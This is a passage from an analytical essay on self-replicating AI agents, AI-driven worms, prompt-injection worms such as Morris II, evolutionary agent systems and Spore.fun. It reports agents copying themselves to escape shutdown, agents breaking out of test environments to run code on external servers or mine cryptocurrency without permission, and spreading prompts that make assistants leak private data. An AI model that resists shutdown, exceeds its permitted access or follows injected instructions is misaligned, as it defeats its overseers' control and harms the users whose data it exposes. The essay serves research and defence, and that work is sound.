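Each agent ran in a container, an isolated environment that behaves much like a separate computer. The researchers instructed it to create a running copy of itself in a second container and gave it the login details for requesting one. The agent had to work out how to transfer its files, install the necessary software and start both the model and the harness. The researchers had deliberately left some necessary software off the agent's list of requirements, so it also had to discover what was missing. A trial succeeded if the model and the harness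 were both running in the new container and the copy answered a greeting from a tester.

Agents based on 11 of the 32 models copied themselves at least once in ten trials. The two best, which used Mistral-Large-Instruct-2411 and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, each succeeded in seven. Success rates correlated fairly strongly (r = 0.69) with scores on LiveBench, a general test of language models, and only agents whose models scored above 39 succeeded.

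The figures for individual models are less reliable. Pan and colleagues give a success rate of 30% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model in their results, but 10% for a model of that size in their introduction. (Parameters are the numbers that make up a model, mostly its weights.) They also report nine successful systems in one passage and eleven in others. Even if 30% is correct, it represents three successes in ten trials, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

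Both containers ran on the same physical server, the agent already had its model's files, and a single reply from the copy counted as proof that it was running. The experiment therefore mainly tested whether an agent could start a working copy of itself. This was still a substantial task, because the agents had no written procedure and had to recover from their own errors.

Pan and colleagues also report successful runs in harder situations. In one, the new container lacked software and disk space. In another, they told the agent to avoid being shut down. In a third, an agent working on an unrelated task learned that people intended to shut it down and copied itself without being explicitly told to. A few successful runs can't establish how often agents would copy themselves unasked.

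The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the Fudan study as "weakly plausible" evidence for autonomous replication and RepliBench as "weakly implausible", meaning weak evidence against it. The two results conflict less than these ratings suggest, because the models in RepliBench had most trouble with identity checks, guarded files and lasting deployments, none of which the Fudan agents faced in their main task. The review also concludes that neither study demonstrated sustained replication through a realistic series of obstacles.

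### Agents that take over machines

An agent doesn't need money or an identity document to copy itself if it can break into somebody else's computer. In May 2026, Air, Volkov and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. Their agents had to find a weakness in a prepared machine, gain access and start a copy there that included a model, the harness and the prompt.

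Agents that ran on a large Qwen model succeeded in 6% to 19% of attempts, depending on the weakness they exploited. A newer, smaller Qwen model, which fits on a single high-end graphics processor (GPU), reached 33%. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 81%, compared with 6% for the earlier Opus 4. An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* called this rise within twelve months the new part of the result.

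But Opus 4.6 copied Qwen's weights, not its own. In von Neumann's terms, it was a constructor building a machine unlike itself from a description the researchers supplied. The new agent would presumably be only as good at copying itself as Qwen is. The 33% result is lower but closer to self-replication, because the parent and the copy used the same model. Air and colleagues report that a successful copy could repeat the process against a new target.

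Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, who work mainly at the University of Toronto, built a worm around a language model. They described it in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, a preprint published in June 2026, before peer review. An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of methods for getting into other machines, so administrators can stop it by repairing the flaws those methods exploit. The Toronto worm uses its model to look for whatever weakness each machine has and plan its attack around it.

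The researchers built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, including servers, workstations and simulated household devices. In each of fifteen runs, they released one agent and left it alone for seven days. On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained full control of 23.1 machines and started copies on 20.4 of them. It reached 5.1 generations on average and seven at most. The researchers checked the machines directly, because a worm that can edit its own code could also produce misleading logs.

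One percentage in the preprint appears to be wrong. Guan and colleagues say that the worm took control of 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 of 33 machines is 70%. Dividing 23.1 by the 31.3 vulnerabilities gives 73.8%. The figure for copies, 61.8% of the network, is correct.

Only 44% of the worm's attempts to gain control of a machine succeeded. The others usually failed because the model had chosen a sensible approach but made mistakes in the code. The worm still spread widely because other copies could try the same machine again. It could also exploit flaws that became public after its model was trained. On three extra machines with such flaws, it gained control in 41 of 67 attempts after reading published material about the flaws.

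Once the worm controlled a machine, it started a copy 88% of the time. The model had been unreliable at this step, so the researchers added tools to the harness that package the worm's code and launch it elsewhere. The model only has to solve problems when the tools fail. This makes the task easier than the one in the Fudan experiment, but the copying is still the worm's own because the tools are part of the harness. Ordinary computer viruses also carry copying routines that their programmers wrote.

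The average of 20.4 copies refers to the harness, not the model. Only five of the 33 machines were set up as GPU machines able to run the model. Copies on the other machines send requests to a model elsewhere, much as Tierra's parasites ran a neighbour's copying routine. In the main experiment, all the copies used a pool of GPUs that the researchers provided. The researchers separately tested whether the worm could also install the model on machines with their own GPUs. It succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%).

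### Small models on cheap devices

Most household devices can't run a powerful model, which limits where a complete copy can run. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026), Zhou and Freeman of the AI company Anthropic studied whether smaller models could get around this limit. In their tests, a model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them.

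The researchers also connected 15 inexpensive Android TV boxes to run one model together. According to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026), a partisan article that quotes Anthropic's post at length, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second. A token is a word or part of a word. At that speed, a 500-token reply would take over twenty minutes.

In simplified tests, GLM-5.2, a much larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the whole process. Freedom Bunker reports that it spread to all eight test machines in four of five trials. But GLM-5.2 was too big for the target devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a small Llama model on each device. The researchers had also left the devices easy to enter and called the result an "upper bound on real-world success".

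Critics therefore deny that the tests demonstrated self-replication, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). They are right if the model counts as part of the agent, because a Llama model is not a copy of GLM-5.2. The Llama model probably also couldn't continue the process alone, because small models still fail to put the steps together.

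Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. They also expect such a replicator to spread slowly, doubling its numbers over a period of days. If it doubled every three days, one copy would become 80,000 in about seven weeks. The Melissa virus reportedly caused more infections than that in under two weeks.

The table compares how much of each stage the agents did themselves in these experiments.

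| Experiment | Computing resources | Model's files | Working copy | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Requested with login details from the researchers | Already on the agent's disk | Model and harness | Had to answer one greeting |
| Air and colleagues | Taken over from prepared machines | Qwen's, even when another model ran the agent | Model, harness and prompt | A copy could make further copies |
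| Guan and colleagues | Taken over from prepared machines, plus a pool of GPUs from the researchers | Copied only in a separate test | Harness in the main runs | Up to seven generations in a week, on an undefended network |
| Zhou and Freeman, test with GLM-5.2 | Taken over from devices left easy to enter | A smaller model's | The smaller model | Not the purpose of the test |

### From the laboratory to real networks

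All these researchers prepared the targets and gave the agents the task. That is a reasonable way to find out what agents can do, because waiting for one to copy itself spontaneously could take a very long time. But it doesn't show how well the same agents would do on networks that people defend.

The Toronto experiment is the clearest example. The researchers put at least one weakness in every machine, and none of the machines ran antivirus software or an active firewall. In a company's network, the worm would have to find a few vulnerable machines among many secure ones while security staff watched for unusual activity. Guan and colleagues acknowledge this and say they weren't testing the worm's ability to find rare targets or evade monitoring. They also deliberately gave it no way to hide, so a criminal's version might be harder to detect.

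Live Science reported that experts thought it was too soon to panic about the experiment by Air and colleagues. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, calls the threat Anthropic described "less novel than it seems". Ordinary malware can reach large numbers of cheap devices. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* gives the example of Kimwolf, a botnet of more than 1.8 million Android devices. A language model adds the ability to deal with an unfamiliar machine, but it needs far more computing power than an ordinary worm.

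The need for computing power is a practical obstacle, since somebody has to supply it, and large file transfers and busy processors are easy to notice. The obstacle may be smaller inside AI companies, where an agent wouldn't need to rent a server or transfer files across the Internet. According to Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TechCrunch that unauthorised copying might be more likely in environments already built to run powerful models.

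These studies and the later news coverage contain no confirmed case of an AI agent spreading complete copies of itself outside a test. Anthropic said in October 2026 that no fully autonomous "rogue replicator" existed yet, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices*.

Live Science describes a December 2025 study in which researchers with links to the Chinese company Alibaba said that an experimental agent had left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. Mining would be a way to obtain resources, which is the first stage of replication. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, they ran code on dozens of servers and copied private evaluation data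 into a public dataset. The article doesn't describe them copying themselves, and running commands on a server is not the same as installing a working agent there.

IBTimes UK also covers a rumour from November 2026 that a superintelligent AI had caused failures at Microsoft, the US aviation authority and a bank. Investigators traced the failures to insufficient network capacity, a router installation and a software bug.

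### What an agent passes on to its copies

An AI agent that passes on an exact copy of its model's weights, and nothing else of its own, replicates without evolving because the copying introduces no heritable variation. The same is true of a computer worm that always copies itself perfectly.

Two instances of the same model can behave differently, because language models usually pick words partly at random. This helped the Toronto worm, since one copy might succeed on a machine where another had failed. But a lucky choice doesn't change the weights, so the next generation doesn't inherit it unless the agent records what it did.

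The prompt, the memory and the harness are more likely sources of heritable variation than the model's weights. They are small, the agent can often edit them, and it may copy them. An agent could in principle also train its model further and pass on the altered weights. But Zhou and Freeman mention that a replicating agent might download its model again from a public site instead of copying its own. The copies would then lack any changes to the weights.

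A new copy of the Toronto worm receives its parent's information about which machines remain, and any password a copy discovers goes into a store that all copies can use. The shared store makes the worm as a whole more effective, but it works against natural selection among the copies, because a lineage gains no advantage over the others from a discovery that benefits every copy equally.

The worm sometimes rewrote parts of its own code after a failure, although the researchers hadn't told it to improve itself. If a copy packages the altered code for its offspring, the change is heritable, and selection can favour it if it helps the worm spread. But the main results are counts of machines and generations, with no comparison of the code of successive copies, so they don't show whether the worm evolved.

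According to Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI*, Anthropic's researchers measured an effect of inheritance by letting instances of the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B read notes left by earlier instances. The success rate rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation. Reading the notes doesn't change a model's weights, so the later instances did better because of the notes they inherited.

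Digital Trends compares this to the theory of the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that organisms pass on characteristics they acquire during their lives. The comparison is apt because an agent can describe what worked and leave out what didn't, so its lineage may improve without many unsuccessful variants dying out first. A Tierra organism couldn't record a useful discovery for its daughter, and its lineage improved only when a random mutation helped.

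A rising success rate isn't enough to demonstrate natural selection, because a single line of agents could improve even if every generation consisted of one agent with one successor. To detect selection, researchers would have to start several lineages with different notes, let them compete for machines, and count the copies each one left. They would also have to check that the notes affected replication itself and not just some other task.

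Such an experiment seems feasible, and its results could differ greatly from those in Avida. Notes can contain mistakes as well as useful advice, and an agent that trusts them may pass the mistakes on. But a bad note is less likely than a random change in machine code to stop the agent from copying itself, as long as the agent doesn't change the part of the harness that contains the copying tools.

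### The self-copying agent and Biota.org's three contrasts

Self-copying agents clearly break Biota.org's rule about reproduction. The successful agents in the Fudan experiment produced working copies of both model and harness, and so did the Toronto worm when it installed its own model. They break the rule even though people told them to copy themselves, because a virus's author also decides that it will replicate.

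Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 are less clear cases. Each started agents that ran on a different model, so neither reproduced itself completely. Someone who thinks of an agent as its harness, with the model as a replaceable part, could still say that Opus 4.6 reproduced, since Air and colleagues report that the harness and prompt were copied too.

Most of these agents still differ from digital biota in that their goals come from people. They copied themselves because researchers asked them to or built them to spread, and a copy can inherit that purpose. In the experiment by Air and colleagues, the copy received the prompt along with the model, so it could attack another machine without a new instruction from a person. Like Xerox's early worms, it could both copy itself and follow an outside goal.

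The Fudan agent that copied itself to avoid a shutdown may be an exception, since nobody had asked it to replicate. But Pan and colleagues describe the copying as a way to survive and fulfil a longer-term goal, which makes replication an instrumental goal in Castelfranchi's sense rather than a purpose of the agent's own.

Biota.org also said that agents have only limited control of their own functioning. The Toronto worm has more control over what it does than any of the older worms on the group's list, because it can try a different plan when one fails. Control can also mean running beyond an operator's reach, which depends on where the agent's model is. The developer of a closed model can cut off an agent that relies on it by refusing the agent's requests, even if the harness has spread to thousands of machines. Nobody can do this to an agent that carries an open-weight model, and a copy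 of the Toronto worm that loses its connection to one model can switch to another that the worm has installed elsewhere.

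## Bred AI agents, spreading prompts and agents on blockchains

Researchers can breed AI agents that never copy themselves, and ordinary AI agents can spread self-copying text. Some developers have given agents their own money that they can spend on offspring. In these systems, properties that Biota.org expected to find together occur separately. To compare the systems, we need to know what multiplies, what makes the copies, how the copies come to differ, what determines which ones last, and whose goal the process serves.

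### Breeding programs and agents for a score

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, improves computer programs by evolutionary search. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues explain in *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores the results. A controller program then repeats five steps:

1. It takes a parent program from a database, along with some earlier programs as inspiration.
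2. It puts them into a prompt, usually with their scores.
3. A language model proposes changes to the parent.
4. The controller applies the changes and scores the new program.
5. It stores the new program and its scores in the database.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (square tables of numbers) of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method Volker Strassen published in 1969. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer for about 75% and improved on it for about 20%. It also produced a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources.

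The programs in the database multiply matrices or schedule jobs, and the controller copies them. AlphaEvolve itself stays mostly the same, although it can evolve some of the instructions in its prompts. One of its results sped up the training of Gemini, the family of models it runs on, by 1%. That speedup might help a later version of AlphaEvolve, but it isn't reproduction.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the loop as one that "mimics natural selection". In Ray's terms, it is artificial selection, because the user normally provides the scoring function. Writing that function can be hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions.

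*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that evolves coding agents. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so the Darwin Gödel Machine uses tests instead.

An outer program picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent examines the logs of its own tests, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code. The outer program then tests the resulting agent on programming tasks. It discards agents that don't run or can no longer edit code, and archives the rest, including some that score worse than their parents.

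The archive also protects against bad edits, because the outer program keeps the parent and can always go back and try a different change.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best Polyglot agent had scored 38% on the 50 tasks used during the search, so some of its improvement didn't carry over to the full set. The SWE-bench figure may be inflated because it comes from tasks that the search used.

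Much of the improvement seems to be general. The agent bred on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score. When Zhang and colleagues switched to a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original harness scored 19% on SWE-bench and the evolved harness scored 59.5%. The search never changed the models' weights, so the inherited improvements were all in the harness.

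Unlike a candidate in an ordinary genetic algorithm, an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine writes the changes to its offspring's code. It still doesn't replicate itself. An outer program chooses the parent, assigns it the task of changing its code, stores the result and starts the new agent. If that program stopped, the agents would have no further offspring. Although the agents in the Fudan experiment acted on a researcher's instructions, they transferred their own files and started the copies themselves.

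The Darwin Gödel Machine also relies on a fixed, handwritten procedure for turning test results into suggestions for the next change. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that procedure part of the code an agent can edit. A hyperagent can therefore pass on better ways of producing variants as well as better ways of doing tasks, whereas Tierra's organisms had no such control over their mutations.

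The researchers tested hyperagents on tasks including predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The median test score rose from 0 to 0.71, compared with 0.63 for a program that people had designed. The starting score of 0 is misleading because the first agent gave its answers in the wrong format, and fixing that produced part of the gain. When the researchers kept the improvement procedure fixed, the median stayed at 0.

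People still set the goal. The scoring rules were fixed throughout, and the method of choosing parents was fixed in the main experiments. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

Candidates still don't copy themselves when the score is removed. In Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, AI agents chose images from a shared archive and bred new ones from them, with no target image or definition of progress. The images depended on the agents for every copy. The agents tended to return to the same kinds of image more than people did.

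### Prompts that spread from agent to agent

AI agents read emails, web pages and messages from other agents. An agent may mistake instructions in that material for ones it should follow, a weakness known as prompt injection. If a text causes one agent to copy it into an outgoing message, the agent that receives the message may copy it too. A chain letter spreads in much the same way, except that people copy it.

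Cohen and colleagues demonstrated spreading prompts in 2024 with Morris II, named after the 1988 worm. (This is not the Cohen who defined computer viruses in 1987.) They built a closed system of AI email assistants and used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a malicious text could make an assistant copy the text and add private information to the emails it wrote.

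In a test with 20 successive hops between assistants, copying and leaking both worked almost every time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, the success rate fell to 64%. If that means 64% of the chains were intact at the end, each hop succeeded about 98% of the time. Both models date from 2024, so these figures may not apply to current models.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a finding that an ordinary computer virus persists only if it spreads fast enough compared with the rate at which people clean machines, so reliable copying isn't enough for an outbreak. In one version of Morris II, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. At that rate, an infected assistant would have to send more than five messages, on average, before somebody cleaned it, or the outbreak would shrink.

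Later researchers have tried less artificial settings. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) describes work by Lee and Tiwari on "prompt infection", in which malicious instructions spread through messages between agents. *AgentWorm* (2026) criticises Morris II as synthetic or narrow and claims the first complete demonstration in an agent ecosystem of the size people actually use. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports spread between different kinds of agent software without human action and proposes a defence. These are all experiments, including Morris II, which was not an outbreak on public email systems.

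Agents that use the same model are easier targets, because a text that works on one is likely to work on the others. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* examined 15 academic designs for AI trading systems. Twelve used models from the GPT-4 family, and ten passed free text between their agents.

In all these cases the text replicates and the AI agent is its host. If a malicious text spreads to a hundred assistants, there are a hundred more copies of the text but no more assistants. The T4 virus depends on a bacterium in a similar way. The Toronto worm was different because its harness, an essential part of the agent, made copies of itself.

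The model copies the text, but the text contributes more to its own copying than a photocopied page does, because it contains the instruction that makes the assistant send it on.

Items on EvoMap, a network on which AI agents publish reusable material for one another, carry no such instruction and spread only if another agent finds them and has a use for them. Ye et al. (2026) collected data on 128,000 agents and 1.5 million published items and found that 98% of the items had never been reused.

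Biota.org defined digital biota as software, and an email isn't normally a program, so it is less obvious that a text can qualify. But macro viruses live in documents and count as viruses because Word runs the instructions in those documents. A language model can act on an email in a comparable way, so it seems reasonable to count a spreading prompt as a digital biote when there are agents to read it. In an inbox that only people read, the same text replicates only if somebody decides to forward it.

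Spreading prompts might also evolve. A model could reword the text while copying it, and the next agent would copy the new wording. Many rewordings would probably still work, since language models can follow the same instruction phrased in different ways. Wordings that agents passed on more often would become more common without anyone scoring them, which would be natural selection. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to compare the wordings and measure how well each one spread, not just count how often prompts passed from one agent to another.

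An agent infected by the text still works for its user, but it also serves whoever wrote the text. An infected assistant may correctly answer the user's emails while unintentionally helping an attacker by sending them private information.

### Agents that pay for their offspring

An AI agent needs a computer to run on, and someone has to pay for it. Some developers want agents to earn that money themselves on a blockchain, a shared record of transactions that many computers maintain without a central owner. An agent can hold cryptocurrency there and use it to rent computing power.

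*Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024) describes an early project that had a similar aim but used no language model. Its developers put a self-replicating program on a test network in 2022. They wanted to create artificial agents that live for themselves and not as tools for people.

In December 2024, Marvin Tong and the company Phala Network launched Spore.fun, an attempt to breed AI agents in real markets. Each agent issues its own meme coin, a cryptocurrency that people buy mainly as a joke or a gamble, and promotes it on the social network X. If the total value of the agent's coins reaches $500,000, the agent may reproduce. If the coins don't reach that value in the time allowed, for example two weeks, the agent is supposed to destroy itself.

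The project's slogan was "AI must be created only by AI". Under the design, a successful agent copies a file of settings, such as how often to post, makes random changes and starts offspring with the new settings. The agents run inside protected areas of computer chips, which are meant to stop even the machine's owner from seeing or changing what the agents do.

*Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) draws on 17,214 posts by the original agent, records of blockchain transactions and interviews with two of the developers. The reproduction routine worked, producing two offspring, named Adam and Eve, followed by generations of six, four and one. But by 18 May 2025 all thirteen descendants were dead and only the original agent was still running.

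People did much of the work that kept the experiment going. Traders known as snipers, some of them automated, bought up new coins as soon as they appeared, which left little for ordinary buyers and threatened the young agents. In response, the developers rewrote the launch procedure for the second generation and again for the third. Programmers made the changes on at least one side of what Hu and Rong describe as an arms race between predators and prey, whereas Tierra's organisms evolved defences against parasites without Ray's help.

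According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), people who owned a parent agent's coins also voted on the characteristics and purpose of its offspring. This is closer to selective breeding by a group of owners than to what the project's slogan describes.

The evidence for heritable variation is also weak. Adam and Eve had identical settings, so the random changes produced no difference between them. They came to post different opinions because each stored its own conversations in memory. Adam rejected a proposal to let the community help design his offspring, and Eve welcomed it. But Tong then wrote a memo setting different rules for the two family lines, so a person helped turn the agents' different memories into differences between their lineages.

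The market's effect on the agents is also hard to interpret. The offspring's early success depended heavily on sudden enthusiasm among buyers, which may have had little to do with the agents' settings. There were only thirteen offspring, and the launch procedure changed between generations, so nobody could tell whether an inherited trait had helped an agent reproduce. Hu and Rong acknowledge that the experiment didn't demonstrate open-ended evolution.

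Hu and Rong report that Spore.fun's developers had a kill switch that could end any agent. X could also suspend an agent's account, and could require a phone number from accounts that post through its programming interface. The protected chips may have kept people from altering a running agent, but they didn't prevent the developers from shutting it down. Yet promoters of such agents often claim that nobody can stop them, and *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) cites Spore.fun in support of the idea that agents can already live on blockchains "with no human able to reach in and stop them".

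In 2026, a group called Conway Research made stronger claims for a project called Automaton. Its creator, Sigil Wen, describes an automaton as a "self-replicating, sovereign AI agent" that needs no human operator and ceases to exist if it can't pay its bills. In an update on the same page, he says he bought more servers for Conway Cloud. OKX's *Conway's "Autonomous AI" Experiment* points out that the agent's code is open but the service that keeps it running is closed. An agent that needs this service still depends on the people who run it, even if it pays them.

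It is also unclear how many automatons can earn enough to pay their own costs. TBPN Digest (2026), summarising an interview with Wen, says that he was deliberately vague about which ways of making money worked and that most attempts fail. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of AI agents and blockchains, lists agents that fund themselves from their own tokens among the emptiest parts of the field. To support the claim of self-replication, Conway Research would need to show how many automatons had paid for offspring using only their own earnings.

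### Properties that come apart

| What multiplies | Self-replication | Heritable variation | Selection | Source of goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs in AlphaEvolve and agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine | No. An outer program makes and stores the copies | Yes, in their code | Artificial, by test scores | The user or the researchers |
| Spreading prompts | Yes, with AI agents as hosts | Possible, if an agent rewords the text | Natural, if some wordings spread better | The author of the text |
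| Spore.fun agents | Yes, through a routine and services that people supplied | Planned, but with little evidence that it mattered | Buyers' demand, measured against a threshold the developers set | The developers, with votes by token holders |

The agents that don't copy themselves showed the clearest heritable improvement. Spreading prompts copy themselves well, but so far there is only a plausible argument that they could evolve. People set the goals in every row. Biota.org expected programs with outside goals not to reproduce, but spreading prompts and Spore.fun agents have outside goals and do reproduce.

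Biota.org's basic requirement of self-replication is a useful test for digital biota, as long as we first specify what is supposed to replicate. It is more useful than requiring all these properties, which would exclude every row of the table, or accepting any one of them, which would include nearly all software that people have improved by testing. When a malicious prompt reaches a coding agent, the prompt may be a digital biote while the agent is not, and deleting the agent would not remove the copies of the prompt it had already sent.

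## How reproduction changes the control of software

If an operator starts 1,000 bots and an administrator shuts down 999 of them, the last one can still do damage, but it will remain the only one unless somebody starts more. If the survivor is instead a program that copies itself, and its numbers double every day, there will be 1,024 copies in ten days and the administrator will have to start over.

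### How many copies defenders have to remove

Suppose each instance of a program makes R copies of itself unless somebody removes it first, and defenders remove a share p of the instances before they copy. Each generation is then R(1 − p) times as large as the one before, so the population shrinks only if

R(1 − p) < 1, which means p > 1 − 1/R

Defenders have to remove more than 67% of each generation in time if R is 3, and more than 90% if R is 10. Removing 80% of a fixed set of bots leaves a fifth of them, but when R is 10, a population that loses 80% of every generation still doubles each generation.

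Only programs removed before they copy themselves count towards p, so defenders have to act quickly. In 1983, Cohen ran five attacks with an experimental virus on a Unix computer. Each gave him full rights over the system in under an hour, and the average was under 30 minutes, so an administrator who checked once a day would have been too late. Cohen kept the experiments under control by carrying out every infection by hand, so the virus could not spread without him.

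Defenders can also lower R by protecting machines before a program reaches them. If repairs protect half of the machines it would have reached, R falls by half. Cohen's early measurements on another Unix system suggested that a few users did most of the sharing and that protecting them could slow a virus greatly. R also falls as a program runs out of new machines, so no program doubles daily for long. The Toronto worm, for example, was on a network of only 33 machines.

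These formulas describe averages, and a lone survivor may be unlucky. Suppose the number of copies each instance makes varies at random around an average of two, following a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of independent chance events). The survivor then has a 13.5% chance of making no copies at all. Its line can also die out later, if every copy's own line does. If q is the chance that one instance's line dies out, k copies all fail with probability q^k, and averaging over the possible values of k gives

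q = e^(−2(1 − q))

The solution below 1 is about 0.20, so without intervention, a single survivor's line dies out about 20% of the time. If there are three survivors, the chance that all their lines die out is less than 1%.

Removal can therefore help even when p is below the threshold. If defenders catch 40% of instances in time, the average falls from 2 to 1.2, and the line of a single survivor dies out about 69% of the time. The same catch rate would almost certainly fail to eliminate the lines of a thousand survivors.

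### Cleaning machines that can catch it again

The arithmetic assumes that a removed copy stays removed. Cohen pointed out that if a system keeps running during the clean-up, a disinfected program can catch the virus again from one that is still infected. He thought removal would probably fail unless the administrator interrupted some services or the removal program spread faster than the virus. A compromise is to isolate a few users, clean their files and move on to the next group, while everyone else continues working.

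Some viruses are harder to remove because they stay in a computer's memory. Spafford describes viruses that remain there after the infected program has closed and infect other programs as the user opens them, until the computer restarts. Cleaning the disk while such a virus is active achieves little, because the virus can infect the cleaned programs again.

Restoring a backup can also bring back a virus. Cohen considered deleting every file written since the infection began, which works without identifying the virus. But if the virus did nothing noticeable for months, the administrator would also have to discard months of backups.

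An ordinary bot can also return after removal, but only if its operator reinstalls it, and the administrator or the police may be able to stop the operator. A worm that spreads by itself can return without anyone reinstalling it, so there is no such person to stop.

### Two worms that escaped their authors' control

John Shoch and Jon Hupp described the worms they built at Xerox in their 1982 paper, *The "Worm" Programs*. A worm consisted of segments, each running on a different machine. The segments kept in contact, and if one disappeared, the others found an idle machine and started a replacement. This copying was meant to keep the worm at its intended size rather than let it grow indefinitely.

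One night, Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running. By morning, machines all over the building had crashed. When people restarted them, the worm loaded itself again and the machines crashed again. A copy of the program had apparently become corrupted. Cohen mentions the episode in a single sentence, as an accidental denial of service.

Shoch and Hupp had built in an emergency stop, a message that shut down every segment. It worked, although about a hundred machines were already out of action. A stop signal makes p equal to 100% whatever R is, as long as every copy still responds to it. In a population that mutates, selection would favour copies that had lost the ability to respond, because they and their descendants would survive the signal.

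Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, also tried to limit the number of copies of his 1988 worm. The worm checked whether a machine already had a copy. But an administrator could have protected a machine by making it falsely report a copy, so Morris had the worm copy itself anyway one time in seven. According to the appeals court that upheld his conviction, he underestimated how often the worm would check the same machine. If it checked a machine 70 times, it would add about ten unnecessary copies.

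The extra copies slowed machines until they were unusable. Spafford writes that the worm replicated on thousands of computers and clogged machines and networks. Morris had no signal that could stop the worm. He and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill it, but the court found that the congested network delayed the message until it was too late.

In both cases, the author intended to limit the number of copies, but the limit failed, apparently because of a corrupted file in the first case and a bad estimate in the second. Neither worm had to evolve or pursue goals of its own to get out of control.

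### Why no program can detect every virus

Defenders would have an easier job if a program could examine any other program and always report correctly whether it was a virus. Cohen proved that this is impossible. Suppose such a detector exists, and call it D. Someone can then write a program that runs D on its own code and does the opposite of what D reports:

1. If D reports that the program is a virus, the program infects nothing. It is therefore not a virus, and D is wrong.
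2. If D reports that the program is not a virus, it infects other programs. It is therefore a virus, and D is wrong again.

D misclassifies this program, so no detector can classify every program correctly. Replacing "infects other programs" with "copies itself to another machine" gives the same result for worms. So no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it is a digital biote.

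Watching what programs do instead of reading their code doesn't avoid the problem. Cohen's example was a compiler, which can compile a new version of itself and so counts as a virus under his definition. It does this only when somebody gives it the right source code, so a monitor would have to recognise that input in advance. Whether a coding agent copies itself can likewise depend on what it reads.

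Cohen also proved that no program can always determine whether two versions of a virus are equivalent. This matters for viruses that rewrite their own code, because a defender who has analysed one version wants to know whether the next behaves the same way.

Despite the proofs, any particular virus can be detected. A scanner can stop Cohen's sample virus, for instance, by refusing to run files that begin with the virus's marker number. The virus's author can then change the number, and the defender can update the scanner. Neither side can win permanently with a fixed method, but a scanner can still stop the viruses in circulation.

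A virus detector can be useful even if it makes mistakes. One that flagged every program would never miss a virus, but it would make the computer unusable. Cohen suggested accepting both false alarms and missed viruses, and setting a threshold for suspicious activity, such as an unusual number of users affecting the same files. A virus writer who knew the threshold could avoid detection by making the virus infect files slowly enough to stay below it, but the slower spread would give defenders more time.

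A detector doesn't have to be perfect to end an outbreak. If each undetected instance makes 10 copies on average (R = 10) and the detector catches 95% of instances before they copy, each generation is half the size of the last, and the population eventually dies out.

### Benevolent viruses

Cohen didn't think viruses had to be harmful. He cited studies suggesting that his compression virus, which asks the user's permission, could more than halve the space program files take up, though programs would start more slowly because they would have to decompress first. In *A Case for Benevolent Viruses* (1991), he argued that self-replicating programs could do useful work such as maintaining computer systems.

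Spafford reported that most people in the field considered "good virus" a contradiction in terms. The disagreement was partly about how to define a virus. He noted that Cohen's formal definition covers any program capable of self-reproduction, including compilers and even ordinary file-transfer programs. Almost everyone accepts that some of those are benevolent.

The antivirus researcher Vesselin Bontchev made the fuller case against benevolent viruses in *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?* (1994). He objected that the author of a virus can't control where it goes once it is released, and that any bug in the code spreads with it. He also objected that a virus changes other people's programs without their consent, and argued that an ordinary program could do the same useful work without replicating.

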